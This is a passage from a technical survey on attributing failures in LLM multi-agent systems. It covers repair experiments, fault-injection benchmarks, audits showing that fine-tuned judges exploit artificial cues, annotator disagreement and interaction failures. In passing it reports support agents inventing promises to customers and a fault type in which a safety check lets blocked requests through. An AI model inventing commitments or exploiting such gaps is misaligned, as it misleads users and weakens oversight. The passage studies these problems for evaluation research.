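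Their own method looks for symptoms in the log. Fixed rules flag steps that break a requirement of the task, repeat earlier work, ignore an error or contradict the agent's plan. A language model confirms or rejects each flag. The method then uses SymTrace to replay the run up to the first step with a high enough score, and adds an instruction that describes the symptom.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
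|---|---|---|
| Symptom-based correction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Unguided rerun | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with general criticism | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| General instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| General instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The symptom-based method did best on all three systems. It outperformed restarting from a random step, which shows that restarting partway through a run is not enough by itself. However, the two conditions differ in both the step and the instruction. To separate these effects, Luan and colleagues would also have needed to test the general instruction at the suspicious step and the symptom-based instruction at a random one.

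The unguided reruns may also have been weaker than they sound, which makes the 6.90% a doubtful estimate of what ordinary retries can achieve. On CrewAI, they repaired 7 of 184 failures, so the other 177 should have used all three attempts, for a total of at least 538. The published count is only 254 model calls, fewer than one for every two attempts. Either the count is incomplete or many attempts ended before the system called a model. The rerun prompt also asked for only the final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged agents from gathering that evidence.

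Even if the method reliably did better than reruns, that would not show that it finds causes. It scores steps higher if they are easy to repair and lower if they are near the end, and Luan and colleagues say they do not claim that the chosen step is the root cause.

Success is also an imperfect measure of repair. In the Chicago snowfall task, an unguided rerun succeeded by guessing. The two methods that used feedback both produced the answer that the rate could not be determined from the available data, and the grader counted both as failures.

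### A wrong diagnosis that works and a right one that fails

In the six-step revenue run, the searcher had the right table but reported America's revenue as 47 million instead of 50 million. Suppose a developer wrongly blames the analyst and tells it to check every figure against the table before adding. The analyst corrects the figure to 50 million, and the run succeeds. But the analyst had added its original inputs correctly, so the new instruction worked by adding a check that caught the searcher's mistake.

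A second developer correctly blames the searcher and tells it to read the 2024 column again. But the searcher runs on a small model that keeps confusing the columns, so it reports 47 again and the run fails. If repeated runs gave the same results, DoVer would label the first diagnosis confirmed and the second refuted. A "refuted" label can therefore mean that the diagnosis was wrong, that the correction was too weak, or that the run contained a second mistake.

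DoVer does better when an agent visibly fails to follow an instruction. In one GAIA task, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the end of an article and look for a linked paper. The agent could only scroll one page at a time and never reached the end, so the verdict was inconclusive. Ma and colleagues then added a tool for jumping to the end of a page and improved the handling of PDF files. With these changes, DoVer's edits solved this task and two others that had been inconclusive. Ma and colleagues do not report whether the improved agents would have solved the tasks without the edits.

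Several controls can separate these explanations.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The repair succeeded by chance | Placebo reruns from the same step | They succeed clearly less often |
| Any reminder to be careful would have helped | A general instruction at the same step | It helps less than the specific correction |
| The correction contained a hint | Write it without access to the answer, and give the same information at another step | It still works, but only at the suspected step |
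| The correction bypassed an earlier mistake | Give the suspected agent correct inputs and its original instruction | The agent still makes the mistake |
| The agent could not carry out the fix | Replace its output with a correct one | The run now succeeds |

Given the correct inputs of 40 and 50, the analyst would write "90 million" without any new instruction, so the analyst is not at fault. Replacing the searcher's summary with the correct figures would also produce the right answer, so the failed correction is no reason to reject the second diagnosis. Because this replacement itself adds information, it is most useful for defending a diagnosis that a failed repair seemed to refute.

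Few published repairs have passed all of these controls, and the gains that Zhang and colleagues report from AgenTracer's feedback have not either.

Someone who only needs this one answer can accept any repair that produces it, as long as the evidence holds up. A permanent change to an agent's instructions needs more testing, both on other runs with the same mistake and on tasks the system already solves. The solved tasks need repeated runs before and after the change, because Luan and colleagues found that successful runs often fail when repeated.

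## Injecting faults to test an attribution method

A replay or a repair tests one diagnosis. To measure how often a method is right, researchers need many failed runs whose causes they already know. Fault injection supplies such runs by causing the failures on purpose. If a run succeeds, and then fails after a researcher puts an error into step 3, the researcher knows without reading the log that step 3 caused the failure.

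The successful run also serves as the counterfactual, since it shows that the task can succeed when the searcher does step 3 properly. An injected label therefore fits the definition of the earliest decisive error well, but it fits the definition based on inevitable failure less well because a later checker could still reject the result.

### From a successful run to a labelled failure

Suppose the revenue system answered the question about 2024 correctly. At step 3 the searcher summarised its table as "Germany 40, America 50", and the final answer was 90 million. A researcher would turn this run into a test case as follows.

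1. Replay the run up to step 3 from its recorded outputs.
2. Inject the error. The searcher now reports 47 for America, the figure for 2023.
3. Let the system continue without further interference.
4. Grade the answer. If it is wrong, keep the run and label the searcher and step 3. If the checker catches the error and the answer is right, discard the run.
5. Remove every sign of the injection, such as the added instruction, markers in the trace and file names that mention the fault.

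The error can enter the run in several places.

| Place of injection | In the revenue run | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt | An added instruction sends the searcher to the 2023 column | The agent writes the error itself, in its own style | The agent may ignore the instruction or mention it |
| The agent's output | A program changes 50 to 47 in the finished summary | The error is certain to appear | The new text may clash with the agent's style or reasoning |
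| The software around the agents | The table request fails, or the summary never reaches the analyst | It resembles an ordinary breakdown, and no agent has to make a mistake | The label names a broken component, not a bad decision |

Researchers also use injected errors as training data, as Zhang and colleagues did for AgenTracer. A flaw in the injection then affects both the test and the attribution methods trained on those errors.

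### Aegis and Who&When Pro

In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 9,533 failed runs from six multi-agent frameworks and six sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge and research. They first collected successful runs in which every agent used GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero with a fixed seed. A second language model then altered either what a chosen agent read or what it wrote, following a plan that named one or more agents and the types of error each should make. The 14 error types come from MAST, a catalogue that other researchers had compiled from more than 150 natural failures. Kong and colleagues kept an altered run only if it failed, and used the plan as the run's label.

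The label therefore lists a set of agents and error types, but no step. Kong and colleagues report that several small models trained on this data matched or beat commercial models at least ten times their size. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) later tested GPT-4.1 on 600 of the runs, and it identified exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of them.

Kong and colleagues reason that any new failure under such predictable settings must come from the injection. This is doubtful, because when Luan and colleagues restarted successful runs at temperature zero, most of those runs failed at least once. If the plan names two agents, the label also marks both as at fault, even when one of the errors would have been harmless on its own.

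*Who&When Pro*, which Liu, Xi and colleagues published in 2026, replays the successful beginning of a run exactly before it injects an error, so chance can affect only what follows. It contains 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks in three modalities, including text and video. According to Xu and Gao, the program adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and resumes the run. The label gives the agent, the step and one of 17 types of error. In two of the frameworks, where agents work in rounds, the label gives the round instead of the step.

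Xu and Gao used the benchmark's own prompt on its 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 50.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 51.4%, but they correctly identified the agent, step and error type together in only 25.1% and 22.8%, respectively. Training can raise scores on this benchmark. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the small model Qwen3.5-9B together with the software it works through, and the pair beat the much larger Qwen3.8-Max by 4.4 points in agent accuracy.

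### AgentChaosBench and faults outside the agents

Many breakdowns have nothing to do with an agent's judgement. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaosBench to test whether a model can recognise such breakdowns from a trace. They took five applications, such as one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates, and ran each on five inputs, once with each of ten types of fault and once without a fault as a control. This gives 275 traces, including 25 controls.

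A small program between the agents and their tools injects a fault by delaying a reply, returning an error, altering a result or sending a request to the wrong place. All agents use the same model on a local server with random sampling turned off, and each faulty trace is paired with a fault-free trace from the same input. The label gives the type of fault and, for all but one type, the affected component.

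Unlike the other two benchmarks, AgentChaosBench does not require the task to fail. It checks instead that the fault left its intended signal, such as at least three identical calls for a loop. A tool that responds 15 seconds late may not change the final answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can find a fault, even if that fault did not cause a failure.

The models did poorly, though better than the roughly 9% expected from guessing. From a shortened trace with one line per operation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right type of fault in 24.8% of faulty cases, and four smaller Qwen models did so in 13.6% to 19.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got both the type and the component right in 22% of the cases whose label includes a component. The table shows how often the right type was among a model's first three suggestions, out of 25 cases each.

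| Fault | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 | 25 |
| A request to another agent times out | 23 | 20 |
| A tool answers 15 seconds late | 11 | 9 |
| A request goes to the wrong agent | 10 | 3 |
| An agent repeats the same call | 2 | 6 |
| A tool's output is altered | 4 | 5 |
| An oversized response floods the model's input | 0 | 1 |
| A safety check lets through a request it should block | 1 | 1 |
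| No fault (recognised as such) | 22 | 24 |

Explicit error messages are easy to recognise, but some faults are visible only to someone who knows what normally happens. When Qwen3-14B was also shown the matching fault-free trace, its score rose by 55 points on oversized responses and 35 on slow tools, but it didn't improve on bypassed safety checks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the normal check also passes a harmless request, so the two traces look alike. But bypassing the check changes nothing in that case, so "no fault" is a reasonable answer.

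These models were not trained on the benchmark. A model trained on it could learn its peculiarities, such as the fixed delay of about 15 seconds, so a high score would need to be checked with delays of other lengths.

### Finding the planted step from one step's text

In an October 2026 audit, Xu and Gao examined whether high scores on injected failures show that a judge can diagnose a run. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it has not found one. A judge should have to compare the two steps to notice the contradiction. But if the injected text is worded differently from the agent's usual text, a judge can pick it out without comparing the steps. Xu and Gao call such a giveaway a cue and propose four tests for it.

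Their first test, input restriction, gives a simple program only part of the run and measures whether it can still predict the label. The main program they used is a classifier that scores the words of each step separately and names the step with the highest score:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_{1 \le t \le T} s(x_t, t, T).$$

Here $x_t$ is the text of step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The score $s$ uses nothing from other steps, so the program cannot compare steps. Xu and Gao trained the program on some tasks and tested it on others.

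Only two of the eight text systems in Who&When Pro, ALFAgent and smolagents, record the agent's reasoning at each step. Given only that reasoning, the classifier found the planted step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 smolagents runs. Without the reasoning, it found the step in 21.2% of ALFAgent runs and 72.1% of smolagents runs.

Some of the planted text is conspicuous. In 46 ALFAgent runs, the reasoning at the faulty step begins "Repetitive loop", which no agent would normally write about itself. The classifier still found 98.4% of the faulty steps after Xu and Gao deleted phrases like this and retrained it. It relied mostly on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

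This does not prove that the injection left an artificial trace. In another run, the agent argues that a CD can substitute for a cellphone, and a careful reader might spot that mistake from that step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish plainly stated errors from traces of the injection. Either way, a judge can get a top score on these runs without comparing steps.

ALFAgent's runs have a second cue that is certainly artificial. The program records no more reasoning once it resumes a run after the injection. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore right in 310 of 311 runs, without using the content of the steps. Many labels elsewhere in the benchmark can also be predicted from position. A rule that always picks either the last or the second-to-last step, depending on the system, is right in 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs.

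### Moving the cue

A cue may exist without a judge relying on it. The second test, cue following, moves the cue, leaves the error where it is and records whether the judge's answer moves too. Let $f(X)$ be the step that the judge names in run $X$, $c(X)$ the step that the cue points to, and $X'$ the run after the change. The follow rate is

$$F = \Pr[\,f(X') = c(X') \mid f(X) = c(X),\ c(X') \ne c(X)\,].$$

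In ALFAgent's runs, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a plausible sentence of reasoning for every empty field after the error, so that the reasoning continued to the last step, step 30. They tested ordinary judges and two small Qwen models, each of which they had fine-tuned on ALFAgent's labels in two separate training runs.

| Judge | Original runs | With reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
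| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

On the original runs, the fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. When the cue was removed, they lost between 31 and 99 points, although the error and everything before it stayed the same. The ordinary judges lost at most 9. A developer who chose a judge by its score on the original runs would have picked the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is useless without the cue.

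The follow rate alone would not have shown the drop in accuracy. At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to step 30, and the other answers that became wrong moved to different steps after the error. Xu and Gao therefore recommend reporting the change in accuracy too. The larger fine-tuned model still did better than GPT-4.1 after the change, so it had learned more than where the reasoning stops. It may have learned to recognise mistakes, or only the wording that the simple classifier also detects.

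This experiment covers one system and one way of injecting errors, so it shows that the problem can be severe, but not how common it is among trained judges.

### Residual accuracy and the mix of failures

When a simple rule and a judge have similar scores, they may be solving different cases. The third test, residual accuracy, is the judge's accuracy on the runs that the simple rule gets wrong. Let $G$ be the share of all runs that only the judge gets right and $L$ the share that only the rule gets right. The judge's lead is then

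$$\text{accuracy of the judge} - \text{accuracy of the rule} = G - L.$$

On 168 runs of a video-analysis agent in Who&When Pro, GPT-4.1 found the error in 27 of the 45 runs where a rule of always naming the last step was wrong, a residual accuracy of 60%. But it missed 39 errors that the rule found, so its overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower than the rule's.

The fourth test, aggregation, checks whether a ranking holds when the mix of failures or the measure changes. Xu and Gao applied it to AFTraj, a dataset introduced in *AgentForesight* (2026) that combines injected and natural failures in coding, mathematics and tasks that use tools. A method receives the run one turn at a time and is correct if its first alarm identifies the labelled turn. The test set has 108 injected and 55 natural failures.

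| Method | Injected | Natural | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads only the current turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal numbers | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie exactly, with 82 correct answers each, but only 36 of these are the same failures. A developer who has to diagnose natural failures would find GPT-4.1 far more useful. The top place also depends on the mix. If $w$ is the weight given to injected failures, the lead of the classifier on internal numbers over DeepSeek V4 Pro, in points, is

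$$13.89\,w - 23.64\,(1-w),$$

which is positive only when $w$ exceeds 63.0%. The dataset happens to contain 66.3%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the crossing point extends from 38% to 92%, so the test set cannot really rank the two.

Part of the contrast may come from the tasks, because every coding failure in the test set is injected, while most failures in tool-based tasks are natural. Among the 68 tool-based failures alone, the word classifier's advantage on injected failures shrinks from 46 points to 12.5 and is no longer statistically clear.

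The model trained in *AgentForesight* scored 66.4 on AFTraj's exact-match measure, almost 20 points above the best commercial model. *ReCast*, which learns from a model's internal numbers, had the highest step accuracy in its comparisons on both AFTraj and Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao tested neither method. Both methods also did better than their competitors on Who&When, whose failures arose naturally, which is stronger evidence of their value than a lead on mostly injected failures.

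On Aegis, how far GPT-4.1 outperforms a rule that accuses every agent depends on the measure. Micro-F1 combines precision, the share of accused agents that are at fault, with recall, the share of faulty agents that the method accuses. GPT-4.1 scores 50.0% on it, and the rule scores 49.2%. When an answer counts only if it names exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and the rule scores 1.5%. The exact measure is the better one here because accusing everyone doesn't help a developer.

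### What planted errors cannot show

A researcher chooses how often each fault occurs in the test set, so an average over the set does not predict accuracy in use. In AgentChaosBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the right fault among its first three suggestions for 24 of 25 tool errors and 1 of 25 bypassed safety checks. If nine in ten of a company's faults were tool errors and the rest were bypassed checks, its success rate would be 87%, but with the proportions reversed it would be 13%. Taking error types from a catalogue of real failures, as Kong and colleagues did, makes the errors more realistic but doesn't show how common each one is.

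Discarding the runs that still succeed also over-represents obvious errors in the test set. Suppose a researcher plants 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, each in a separate run, and the system fails in 80 runs of the first group and 10 of the second. Obvious errors then make up 89% of the remaining runs. The discarded runs also show which errors the system can recover from, information that a test set of only failures lacks.

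Injection also has to start from a successful run. When Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, the agent failed every time on 28 of them. A set of injected failures could not include those tasks, although a developer may care about them most.

Finally, a kept failure can have a cause other than the planted error. If 20% of continuations would fail even without the injection, and the planted error ruins half of the rest, then 60% of the runs fail, and a third of these would have failed anyway. Some would contain a natural mistake that contributed at least as much to the failure as the planted one, but the test would mark a judge wrong for naming it.

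### A checklist for injected test sets

- Continue each run several times from the chosen step without the injection. Use the run only if these placebo continuations nearly always succeed.
- Plant one error per run. If a run needs several, test whether each causes the failure alone, and label the run accordingly.
- Publish how many errors of each type the researchers planted and how many of those runs still succeeded.
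- Compare the recorded fields before and after the planted step. Missing reasoning, altered formatting or a fixed delay can give the answer away.
- Report the scores of simple rules alongside the judges' scores, including a classifier that reads one step at a time, the best fixed position and a rule that blames every agent.
- Include successful runs. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those mistakes may have been real but harmless, but a judge that nearly always finds fault is a poor guide.
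- Include natural failures from the same kinds of task, and report accuracy on them separately.
- Keep all runs of one task on the same side of the division between training and test data. *Dream2Discern* (2026) found 19 groups of related runs on both sides in AFTraj, affecting 26 of its 332 test runs.
- Test a judge trained on injected errors on a system and an injection method that were not part of its training.

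## Judging an attribution when annotators and methods disagree

Natural failures have no planted error, so people have to decide which step to label. For Who&When, three experts divided the failed runs among themselves, named an agent and a step for each, and noted whether they were sure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The three discussed these cases until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote, and then each checked another's labels. Zhang and colleagues write that several agents often make mistakes in the same run, and that deciding which is the most severe can be subjective.

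### What a consensus label hides

Suppose two experts blame the analyst for the original revenue failure, while the third blames the planner but concedes after a long discussion. The dataset records the analyst and step 3, just as it would if all three had agreed at once. A method that names the planner is scored as wrong either way, even if one expert first gave the same answer.

Ma and colleagues put the average initial disagreement among annotators in Who&When at about 20%. They compared models' answers with the labels and concluded that uncertain labels were a major reason for the mismatches. A single label fits especially badly if the system replanned and tried again during the run.

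The discussion covered only labels that the first reader had doubted. The final check covered others, but someone who sees a colleague's label may accept it even if they would have chosen differently. Labels made independently are better evidence of how much annotators agree. Chen and colleagues report that, before discussion, the experts who labelled TraceElephant reached an agreement of 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

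Labels from language models have the same problem. For *ReCast*, three models labelled 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, two agreed on 346, and people settled the remaining 384. An average over all these runs treats undisputed and contested labels as equally reliable.

### Three experts who did not have to agree

A benchmark can also keep the disagreements, as In, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their MP-Bench contains 289 runs, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from teams assembled by Captain-Agent. Three experts read every run independently, which took about 346 hours in total. They marked each step as correct or incorrect, and for each incorrect step wrote the reason and what the agent should have done.

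Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked as incorrect, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one. According to In and colleagues, experts disagree because they have different ideas of a correct strategy. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

The 56.1% is compatible with the experts agreeing on the cause of most failures, because their instructions were to mark every incorrect action, including repeated ones, and not just the decisive error. In the six-step revenue run, all three might mark the searcher's wrong figure at step 3. One might also mark the wrong number of employees, another the analyst's failure to check its inputs, and the third the checker's approval. Three of the four marked steps would then have only one vote each, even though all three experts had marked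 the decisive error.

Some single votes may also mark real mistakes that the other two experts overlooked. Showing the experts each other's marks and asking whether they accepted them could test this, but the MP-Bench paper reports no such check.

### How the ranking score works

MP-Bench ranks the steps of each run by how many experts marked them and compares a method's ranking with this one. Let $g(s)$ be the number of experts who marked step $s$, let $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ be the method's order, and let $s_1^*, s_2^*, \ldots$ be the experts' order. The linear version of the score, called normalised discounted cumulative gain, is

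$$\text{nDCG@}K = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} g(s_j)/\log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} g(s_j^*)/\log_2(j+1)}.$$

The logarithm gives less weight to later places in the ranking. Suppose all three experts mark step 1 and two of them mark step 3. A method that ranks step 3 before step 1 scores

$$\frac{2 + 3/\log_2 3}{3 + 2/\log_2 3} \approx 0.91.$$

The same method would score zero if the benchmark required an exact match to step 1. The ranking score is fairer to a method that finds both errors, but it is also lenient, since a method that ranks an unmarked step first and step 1 second still scores 0.44.

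In and colleagues gave each model the whole log three times, asked each time for all the errors, and ranked the steps by how many of the three answers included them. The table shows linear nDCG@5.

| Model | Magentic-One | Captain-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
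| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

They conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by assuming that each failure has one correct step. Contested labels probably explain some of the low scores on Who&When, but this experiment cannot show how much. It changed the question, the labels and the scoring at once, used mostly newer models and gave each of them three attempts. A direct test would score the same answers both ways. Even in this experiment, o3-mini scored slightly below a random ranking on Captain-Agent's runs.

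They also suggest that repeated answers from one model reflect the range of expert opinion. If so, turning off random sampling should lower the score substantially, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the exponential version of the measure, which favours steps with more votes, fell only from 0.592 to 0.587. Combining one answer from each of three models helped more. On Magentic-One's runs, the best such combination scored 0.50 on that version, compared with 0.44 for three answers from the best single model.

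### Where the chance of success fell

Agreement with experts, by any measure, does not show that the marked step affected the outcome. In October 2026, Shen and colleagues tested for such an effect by measuring prefix values. They restored 47 failed runs of a coding agent at many points and let the agent continue from there, 15,576 times in all. Four OpenAI models read the same runs and named the earliest mistake in each.

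The four judges often disagreed. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on 21 of the 57 runs (47 failures and 10 successes), and no other pair from different model generations agreed more often. On the failures, the judges named a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. The measured chance of success did not fall at 66% of the named steps. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, the one where the chance of success fell most.

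In one run, the agent had to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 6 it started looking in the wrong part of the code, using a file search that was harmless in itself. Successful continuations fell from 9 of 32 before that step to none of 32 after it. Three judges named step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth, o3, named step 49, where a test passed. In another run, none of the four judges found a mistake, although the chance of success was gone by step 19 and seven of eight fresh starts on the same task succeeded.

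The figure of 7 in 188 makes the judges look worse than the evidence warrants, because the decisive step is hard to measure. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the step with the largest drop in only 28% of repetitions. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The judges were also prompted to find the earliest error that contributed to the failure, which is a different target from the decisive step.

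The 66% figure is more reliable because it does not depend on finding the largest drop, but it is probably too high as well. Most estimates at the named steps used 16 continuations on each side, so if the true chance fell from 0.45 to 0.35, they would still show no drop about a third of the time.

### What restarting shows

A label could still be useful if it showed when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a program restarted the agent at different points with the remaining budget.

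| When to restart | Average step | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0% | 44% |
| Measured restart point | 7 | 29% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 19 | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 19 | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5's label | 39 | 16% | 36% |
| o3's label | 44 | 12% | 41% |
| Always after step 10 | 10 | 37% | 37% |

Overall, restarting at the measured point helps and restarting at a judge's label does not, but on failed runs alone the GPT-6 labels do at least as well as the measured point. Their overall loss comes from successful runs, where these judges also report mistakes and so trigger restarts. No successful run has a measured curve, so the calculation assumes that the measured rule would never restart one and counts no such loss for it.

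A check with real restarts supports part of the result. The agent succeeded in 39% of 240 fresh runs, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued from the restart points. This shows that restarting worked better than continuing in those failures, but not that a program could recognise them in advance. A live program also could not use the measured point, because measuring each curve took an average of 331 continuations.

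The experiment covers one agent working alone, and its 47 failures come from just 18 tasks. Shen and colleagues left out tasks that the agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and dropped about a quarter of the selected runs because they could not restore them exactly. A weaker agent gave similar results on 60 failures, with no measured drop at 63% of the tested labels. Both agents use Qwen models and the same software, so the results may not carry over to groups of agents, where a handover can hide or expose a mistake.

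### Judges that find mistakes in successful runs

A judge that reports a mistake in every run will never miss a failure, so researchers also have to show it successful runs to find out whether it can tell failures from successes. The table compares the judges with two other readers, Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software background, who read 30 of the failures and the same ten successes as plain pages without knowing the outcomes. The last column is the first percentage minus the second.

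| Reader | Mistake reported in failed runs | In successful runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 18 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 18 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 37 points |
| o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 63 points |
| Human | 23 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 67 points |

Ten successful runs are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the contrast is large. However, telling failed runs from successful ones is a different skill from finding the step that caused a failure. The chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that the human had labeled, or at 9 of the 12 tested steps that Claude Opus 5.5 had labeled.

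Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, proposes a stricter version of this subtraction, which compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from. The test used a simulated support desk and a judge with 14 billion parameters. When the judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it reported 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories. These faults had not changed the reply, so the judge saw the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. Its detection rate therefore equaled its false-alarm rate, and the difference was zero.

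When instructed to check every step, the same model reported all the faults of these four types and reported no faults in 100 clean runs. It was still unreliable on promises that the agent had invented in its replies. It always caught one of the four, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases.

### Why the answers differ and what more data can settle

When annotators or methods disagree about what they are trying to identify, more data cannot settle the disagreement. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* finds that studies use "attribution" for identifying agents, steps, types of error, failures of interaction or faults in the workflow. Even experts who all look for a step can read the log correctly and still disagree if they define the cause differently. Someone therefore has to decide what to identify, and what counts as the cause, before counting the annotators' votes.

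More data can partly settle a disagreement about strategy. Suppose one expert thinks the planner must always state the currency, while another expects any competent analyst to convert the figures unprompted. Repeated runs can show which arrangement succeeds more often, but not whether a slightly higher success rate is worth longer instructions, or whether the agents may use an unofficial source. The system's owner has to decide both questions and write the answers into the annotators' guidelines.

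If the log omits what the analyst received, more readers of the same log will only produce more guesses. A fuller record can settle the disagreement, as can a replay if the developer can still restore the run.

Chance affects both judges' answers and measurements, and repetition reduces its effect. When o3 read 20 runs three times each, it gave the same answer all three times on only five of them. Repeating a judge's reading takes little compute, but measuring a small drop takes much more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.45 to 0.35, a developer would need about 300 continuations on each side of the step.

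Repeating a judgment does not correct the judge's bias and can make a biased judge look reliable. GPT-6 Astra gave identical answers on 19 of the 20 repeated runs, but it also reported mistakes in most of the successful runs. Adding a similar judge does not help much either. The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, so a vote among four judges that included both would count nearly the same opinion twice. Checking judges against successful runs and executed replays can reveal such biases.

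Ranking methods by their agreement with other judges can even put the wrong method first. Shen and colleagues ranked methods by how well they matched other judges' labels, and again by how much of the loss in success fell within one step of their answers. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, came first by agreement but fourth by loss, while GPT-6 Astra came first by loss and fourth by agreement. Even with Astra, only 16% of the loss fell within one step of its answers, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step.

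### Reporting an uncertain attribution

A useful report names the definition of the cause, lists the candidate steps with the evidence for each, and admits what nobody checked. For the six-step revenue run, it might read:

> The earliest decisive error is probably step 3, where the searcher took a figure from the wrong year. All three readers marked this step, and the run succeeded in 9 of 20 replays with it changed, compared with 3 of 20 placebo reruns. One reader also marked the checker's approval at step 6, which nobody tested.

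Not every failure allows such an answer, so annotators and judges need other options.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The evidence favours one step over the alternatives | The report above |
| Several steps together | Correcting one is not enough | The searcher uses the wrong year and the analyst also mixes currencies |
| Several candidates | The evidence does not separate them | Readers are split between planner and analyst, and nobody has replayed the run |
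| No single step | Measurements show that the loss is spread out | The chance of success falls by 0.15 at each of four steps |
| Undetermined | The record lacks the necessary evidence | The analyst's input is missing |

The claim that no single step caused a failure is about the run itself and needs its own evidence. A judge's wavering between five steps is not enough to show that the failure was gradual, because the judge may have misread the log. Without replays or other measurements, it is more honest to report several candidate steps.

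Benchmarks would also have to change. If every run has exactly one labelled step, a method that answers "no single step" is always wrong, so its developers have a reason to make it guess. A test set should include runs for which "no single step" is the right answer, and researchers should report how often a method names a step. If a method names a step in 60 of 100 single-cause failures and is right in 30, its accuracy is 50% when it names a step and 30% overall. Developers may care more about the first number if they use the method for triage, and more about the second if they must diagnose every failure.

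Publishing each annotator's first answer along with the final label would let researchers score undisputed and contested runs separately. A method that does well only on undisputed runs may still be useful, although those runs are probably easier. On contested runs, an exact match with the final label may show only that the method gave the same answer as the expert who won the discussion.

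## Testing for failures that no single component caused

Annotators can label a faulty step only if the run contains one. Suppose a planner and an executor book deliveries. The planner's specification requires it to write the day first, so it writes 3 April as "03/04". The executor's specification requires it to read the month first, so it books 4 March. The customer gets the wrong date, although both agents followed their specifications.

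An interaction failure occurs when components that each meet their own specification combine to produce a wrong result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a multi-agent system can fail in ways that its agents do not, partly because each agent sees only part of the situation. Interaction failures can occur even when no agent sends a false message. *Dittany* (2026) describes runs in which several agents complete their assigned work, but their combined outputs leave part of the user's request unanswered.

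Two other kinds of failure can look similar in a log. In one, agents make separate mistakes, as when the searcher takes a figure from the wrong year and the analyst also mixes currencies. In the other, a single mistake spreads, as when the analyst includes the searcher's wrong figure in a sum and the checker approves it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also distinguishes miscoordination, such as a misread message, from an error that spreads.

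A failure at a handover can also be an ordinary component error rather than an interaction failure. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first list the required agents in a fixed format. With one mid-sized model, format errors made up 53% of the incorrect outputs on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and 57% on mathematics problems. These were component errors because the model had broken its own specification.

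### The two-by-two test

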